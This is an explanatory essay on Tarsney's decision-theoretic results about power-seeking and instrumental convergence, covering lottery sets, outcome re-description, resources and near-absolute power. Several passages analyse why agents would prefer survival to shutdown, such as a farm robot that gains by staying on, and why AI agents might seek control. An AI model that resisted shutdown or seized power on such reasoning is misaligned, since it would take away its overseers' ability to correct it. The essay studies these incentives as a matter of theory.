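Any distribution over goals depends on someone's judgement about which goals are likely. Tarsney tries to rely on that judgement as little as possible by comparing what an agent could do from two positions and asking what follows for every distribution in a very broad class.

### Positions as sets of lotteries

In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent may choose its strategy at random, so if it can get either of two lotteries over outcomes, it can also get any mixture of them. If the possible outcomes are three meals, each lottery is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a lottery that gives one meal for certain. A position that always leads to soup corresponds to one corner, a choice between soup and stew to the edge between two corners, and a choice among all three meals to the whole triangle.

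Suppose an agent with an unknown goal must move to one of two positions. Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for a ranking of positions:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one.
- Strict: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute: the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets Tarsney's three conditions on random goals (no favoured outcomes, no goals ruled out, no complete indifference), so a tendency that appears only with IID uniform values isn't enough.

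### Four kinds of greater power

Tarsney then offers four ways for one position to give more power than another.

| Relation | The higher position's set of lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the lower position's set, and more | strict |
| Interiority | surrounds the lower position's set on every side | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains a relabelled copy of the lower position's set, and more | weak |
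| Permuted interiority | surrounds a relabelled copy on every side | strict |

To illustrate inclusion, suppose one door leads to the kitchen and another leads to a hall, from which the agent can go to the kitchen or the library. An agent that prefers the library picks the hall, while one that prefers the kitchen is indifferent between the doors and picks at random. With IID values, the hall's share is therefore ½ + ¼ = 75%. Tarsney proves that the share exceeds 50% for every permitted distribution. If the larger set contains an extra lottery, some goal ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different goals do too, and together these goals always have nonzero probability. Agents that have no use for the extra lottery may choose either position, so convergence isn't absolute.

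Interiority removes those ties. Suppose a canteen serves soup, stew and salad with probability 1/3 each, while a rival lets the customer raise the probability of any one meal to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. A customer who values the meals at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected value of 0.5 at the canteen and 0.625 at the rival. Any customer who isn't indifferent between all three meals does better at the rival, because they can shift some probability from a worse meal to a better one.

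Both relations require the two positions to share outcomes. The permuted forms drop this requirement by letting the modeller relabel outcomes before comparing them, much as Turner and colleagues did in their theorem about copies. Since all shufflings of a goal are equally likely, an agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its copy as the reverse. A position that offers everything in the copy must do at least as well as the copy, which gives weak convergence.

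The extra lotteries may not help, however. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down ranks higher. But the agent is equally likely to go up or down, since it goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down whenever it has the opposite preference. The additional lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

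With permuted interiority, the higher position is better than the lower position's copy for every agent that isn't indifferent to everything. For some goals, the lower position is slightly better than its copy but still worse than the higher position. Those goals make the convergence strict.

It isn't absolute, although the example in Tarsney's appendix doesn't quite show this. It uses a choice between two of four outcomes, which gives a line segment with no interior in the three-dimensional space of lotteries. A valid example needs only three meals. One café serves stew with probability 0.8, and soup and salad with probability 0.1 each. Another lets the customer choose between three lotteries, which give soup 0.9, stew 0.05 and salad 0.05; soup 0.75, stew 0.2 and salad 0.05; or soup 0.75, stew 0.05 and salad 0.2. These three surround the first café's lottery with soup and stew swapped, but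 someone who wants only stew still goes to the first café.

### What merging preserves

If every fine lottery available from position t is also available from position s, then the same holds for coarse lotteries, however the modeller merges outcomes. As before, a fine lottery p becomes a coarse lottery P when the modeller adds up the probabilities within each coarse outcome o. Every coarse lottery available from t comes from a fine lottery that is also available from s, so the coarse set for s contains the coarse set for t.

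The inclusion may stop being strict when outcomes are recorded in less detail. Suppose the stop/go machine after "go" is compared with an identical machine whose 1 button has jammed. The jammed machine can show only 0‑0‑0, while the working one can show any of eight sequences. If only the last screen counts, the working machine still offers more, because it can end on 0 or 1. If the modeller records only whether the machine is running, the two positions are equal.

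Interiority also survives merging, as long as at least two outcomes remain. Suppose s offers every fine lottery within a distance ε of p. Let Q be any coarse lottery within ε of P. For each coarse outcome o, divide the difference Q(o) − P(o) equally among its n(o) fine outcomes. This moves p by a distance of

√( Σ (Q(o) − P(o))² / n(o) ),

which is no more than the distance between P and Q. Position s therefore offers the adjusted fine lottery, and merging turns that lottery into Q. In the example with the canteen, merging soup and stew into "hot meal" gives the canteen a probability of 2/3 for a hot meal, while the rival's customers can choose any probability from 1/2 to 3/4.

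### What splitting can break

Tarsney argues that a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, the one that results when it does nothing. With some idealisation, the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, so surviving gives it at least as much power as being destroyed.

Suppose a harvest succeeds with probability 60% if a farm robot is off, or on but idle. If the robot works, it can choose any probability of success from 10% to 90%. When the only outcomes are "success" and "failure", staying on gives the robot more power by interiority, because 60% lies well inside that range. This would still hold if an idle robot got slightly in the way. But if the modeller also records the electricity meter, which stays at zero only when the robot is off, the lotteries available when it is on and when it is off don't overlap, so neither set includes the other.

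Interiority is especially easy to lose because it requires every lottery from the lower position to give every outcome some probability. It fails if we add even one outcome that the lower position can't produce. It also fails if we record a fair coin toss that neither position can influence. "Soup and heads" and "soup and tails" then always have equal probabilities, so all the lotteries lie on a lower-dimensional slice of the larger space and none has neighbours in every direction. Recording the toss need not change behaviour, since an agent's value for soup is the average of its values for soup with heads and soup with tails. If values are drawn from a continuous distribution, agents still prefer the rival to the canteen with probability 1.

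The problem is more serious if outcomes record the act, as in Gallow's grand worlds, because two acts then never share an outcome. Inclusion fails, but some of the tendency remains. Suppose each outcome splits into a version reached through s and a version reached through t. If s originally offered every outcome that t did and more, swapping the versions turns the set for t into part of the set for s, so permuted inclusion holds. Convergence is also strict, because for some goals t is slightly better than its copy within s but worse than s. In the example of the kitchen and the hall, the hall's probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3. In the example of the canteen and its rival, the rival's share falls from 100% to about 60% if each version of each meal has its own IID normal value.

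This argument assumes that the record contains only the choice between the two positions. If the record also contains what the agent does afterwards, the lower position may gain at least as many outcomes as the higher one.

### Copies that come and go

Permuted inclusion has most of the same problems as counting. Like the theorem about copies, it ranks the choice between kitchen and library above the garden if the garden is a single outcome, but below it if the garden's three benches are separate outcomes.

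A chance split can remove the ranking altogether. If we go back to a single garden outcome and split it by which of three equally common birds is singing there, the garden gives each bird a probability of 1/3. The agent can't copy this lottery on the right, because there are only two outcomes there. It also can't get any single outcome for certain on the left, as it can on the right, so neither side contains a copy of the other. Two birds wouldn't be enough, since the agent could copy an even lottery over two birds by tossing a coin between the kitchen and the library.

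Without a ranking, the predicted choice depends on the distribution of goals. Tarsney contrasts hard-to-please agents with "easy to please" ones, which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible. In an extreme version, an easy-to-please agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, while a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Before the split, both go right with probability 2/3. After it, the easy-to-please agent goes right with probability 4/5 and the hard-to-please agent with probability 2/5.

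Another split can restore a ranking. If the modeller lists two desks in the library as separate places, the agent can choose among three places on the right. It can give each a probability of 1/3, so the right again contains a copy of the left.

### Why no complete ranking works

The four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no relation that ranks every pair can be convergent for every permitted distribution.

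With four outcomes, the proof compares two positions. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's values | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
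| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nearly all agents choose the veto if nearly all are easily pleased, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can satisfy the conditions on goals, provided that a small share of agents have other values. Any ranking of the veto and the boost, including a tie, is therefore wrong for at least one of these populations.

For this pair, a simple rule gives every agent's choice. If the four values are a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d, the veto's expected utility minus the boost's is

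(b + c + d)/3 − (a + b + c + 3d)/6 = ((b + c) − (a + d))/6.

The agent chooses the veto when the sum of the two middle values is greater than the sum of the highest and lowest. If the values are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, this happens with probability 1/2.

Whether an agent is hard to please also depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. An agent that wants only to be in the garden values one of four places. If the modeller splits the garden into nine benches and keeps the goal the same, the agent values nine of twelve outcomes and seems easily pleased. Knowing whether hard-to-please or easily pleased agents are more common would therefore settle the choice between veto and boost only for one particular list of outcomes.

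### An average over events

A modeller can still define a number that ranks every pair, and Tarsney suggests one as an illustration. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "soup or stew". Tarsney's number is the highest probability the agent could give an event, averaged over all events.

If an agent can get any of m outcomes for certain, it can guarantee every event that contains at least one of them. Half of all events leave out a particular outcome, so a share of 2⁻ᵐ leave out all m. The average is therefore

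1 − 2⁻ᵐ.

If the agent faces a single fixed lottery, each event can be paired with its opposite. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the average over all events is exactly 1/2, however finely outcomes are divided.

An event works like a goal that assigns 1 to its members and 0 to everything else, so the formula matches POWER when each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The measure is also related to the one proposed by Heitzig and Potham. Heitzig and Potham's sum over goals would equal this average multiplied by the number of events if every event counted as a goal, success always counted in proportion to its probability, and people always chose the best action.

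Chosen splits raise the average because they add to m, while chance splits lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, a choice between two sure outcomes scores 3/4, but the score drops to 11/16 if a coin toss divides each outcome into two equally likely ones. For the stop/go machine, the number and permuted inclusion change together, while plain inclusion never ranks the two positions.

| What counts as an outcome | Inclusion | Permuted inclusion | Event average after "go" | Event average after "stop" |
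|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or running | no ranking | equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last screen | no ranking | "go" higher | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of screens | no ranking | "go" higher | 255/256 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of screens and presses | no ranking | equal | 255/256 | 255/256 |

The proof about complete rankings also applies to the average. The veto and the boost both score 31/48, or about 0.65, but we can't use that tie to predict anything about populations in which nearly everyone prefers the same one.

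A designer could require from the start that a measure behave well under finer descriptions. When Heitzig and Potham derived their measure of how well a person can attain a goal, they considered adding axioms about refining the model. They decided that the notation would be too complicated and chose the simplest workable formula.

### Free information

An agent can ignore new information and do anything it could have done without it, so information should never shrink its set of lotteries. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

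Suppose one of two closed boxes contains soup and the other contains stew, with both arrangements equally likely. Without looking, the agent gets an even lottery between soup and stew whichever box it opens. If it looks first, it can get either meal for certain or the same even lottery. Looking therefore gives more power by inclusion, and any agent that doesn't value the two meals equally prefers to look.

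This requires the agent not to care whether it has looked. If "soup after looking" and "soup as a surprise" are different outcomes with separate IID uniform values, the agent looks with probability 17/24, or about 71%. In the other cases, it prefers the surprise.

Information can also do harm when other people respond to how the agent will use it. In a game described by Gallow, Sia wants only paperclips, and very reliable predictors have already given her 100 if they predicted that she would later hand one over. They will tell her their prediction before she chooses unless she pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. If she picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen, and can't commit herself in advance, she pays. Once she knew the prediction, she would keep the paperclip, so the predictors would have given her nothing. By paying, she ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. The game involves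 no re-description, and it falls outside Tarsney's argument because the predictors' earlier decision depends on what Sia would do with the information.

### Resources from places the agent doesn't value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) obtain results about resources without drawing goals at random. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. Resources such as energy or technology let an agent take further actions. The agent's utility is the sum of its values for the regions' final states, and it is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

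Suppose the agent can gather resources in a region it is indifferent to, without using up any that it needs elsewhere. If those resources would let it do better in the other regions, it gathers at least some of them under every optimal plan. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the most it could lose there is smaller than the gain elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of places that contain 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent gets a point for each 1 in region A, which contains 0000, and doesn't care about region H, which contains 1011. Using only A, the best it can do is burn two of the 0s and turn the other two into 1s, for 2 points. It can get 4 points by burning all of H and using the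 energy to fill A with 1s.

Because of the additional 2 points, the result still holds under some finer descriptions. If the agent gives each state of H its own value between 0 and 1, no two states differ in value by more than 1 point, so every optimal plan still takes some energy from H, however finely the modeller divides H's states. But if each of H's four places counts as a separate region with a value between 0 and 1, the agent could lose up to 4 points by burning them all. A goal that gives each unburnt place a full point would then protect H.

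The same reasoning works for any extra detail. If adding detail changes the value of each outcome by at most δ, it changes the expected utility of every plan by at most δ. A plan that is better than another by more than 2δ therefore remains better. The farm robot whose goal is a successful harvest gains 0.3 by staying on, so detail that changes each outcome's value by less than 0.15 can't make switching off the better plan.

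The way the modeller divides space and time also determines whether the theorems apply. If A and H count as one region, the agent is no longer indifferent to it, so the theorem about indifference does not apply, even though the agent burns the same bits. The length of a time step matters because the formal definition requires each action to return at least the resources it used. The paper's example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. This fits the definition only if a single step is long enough to include that return.

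Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources. Their proofs show what particular agents would do, but a claim about "most" agents also depends on how goals are counted. If goals assign independent values to full histories, almost all of them depend on how the agent gathered its resources. The conclusion is much better supported for goals that depend on a few results and not on the means.

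### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, and none gives more power when positions are compared by inclusion. Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If an agent can give any outcome a probability of at least 1 − ε, and values lie between 0 and 1, it can expect to come within ε of the value of its favourite outcome. With ε = 0.05 and a favourite outcome worth 1, only an alternative worth more than 0.95 could be better for the agent.

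Merging outcomes never weakens this kind of power, because an agent that can bring about each fine outcome can also bring about the coarse outcome that contains it. Splitting outcomes can weaken it greatly. Suppose a coarse outcome has a probability of 95%, and the modeller also records ten coin tosses that nobody controls. Each of the resulting outcomes then has a probability below 0.1%. An agent that doesn't care about the coins loses nothing, but one that values every combination differently is now very unlikely to get exactly the outcome it wants.

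The agent also has to be indifferent to how it came to power. Tarsney notes that seeking power usually closes off some desirable options, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life". If outcomes are full histories, an agent that has seized control can no longer bring about a history in which it never sought control, so even absolute power would cover only the future. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about AI agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where many others hold power and seeking more is risky.

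One person can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If the outcome also includes who made the suggestion, none of them has absolute power, because no one can make it true that someone else made it. Tarsney expects power to involve at least some rivalry once people want different things and refuse to defer. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek a better position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

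### Whether the results are tautologies

If greater power means having everything one had before and more, agents will unsurprisingly prefer it. Gallow objects that some definitions make power valuable by definition, which makes the claim that it is valuable uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful, but so are birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena if they too require giving nothing up, and nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent machine will acquire them.

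In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin shows how general such a result can be by imagining a magic button that immediately achieves one of the agent's goals, whatever that goal is. Every agent has a reason to press it, however finely actions and outcomes are divided. But an observer can't infer from this which real objects work like the button.

Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition depends on the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority compare sets of lotteries without reference to those ends. The results also imply that agents will take risks for power. The customer who expects 0.5 from the canteen and 0.625 from its rival would accept a chance of just under 20% of getting only the worst meal to reach the rival. With interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything would accept some such risk, although the size of the risk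 depends on the agent's values.

Tarsney's other reply is that the results cover familiar cases such as survival, information and resources. This is a fair answer to the charge that the results are uninteresting, but most of the disagreement is about the idealisations it relies on. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more time to consider and may cause resentment among people with shorter ones. If the outcomes include the time spent choosing or other people's resentment, the longer menu doesn't contain every outcome on the shorter one. An agent that minds these things can reasonably prefer the shorter menu.
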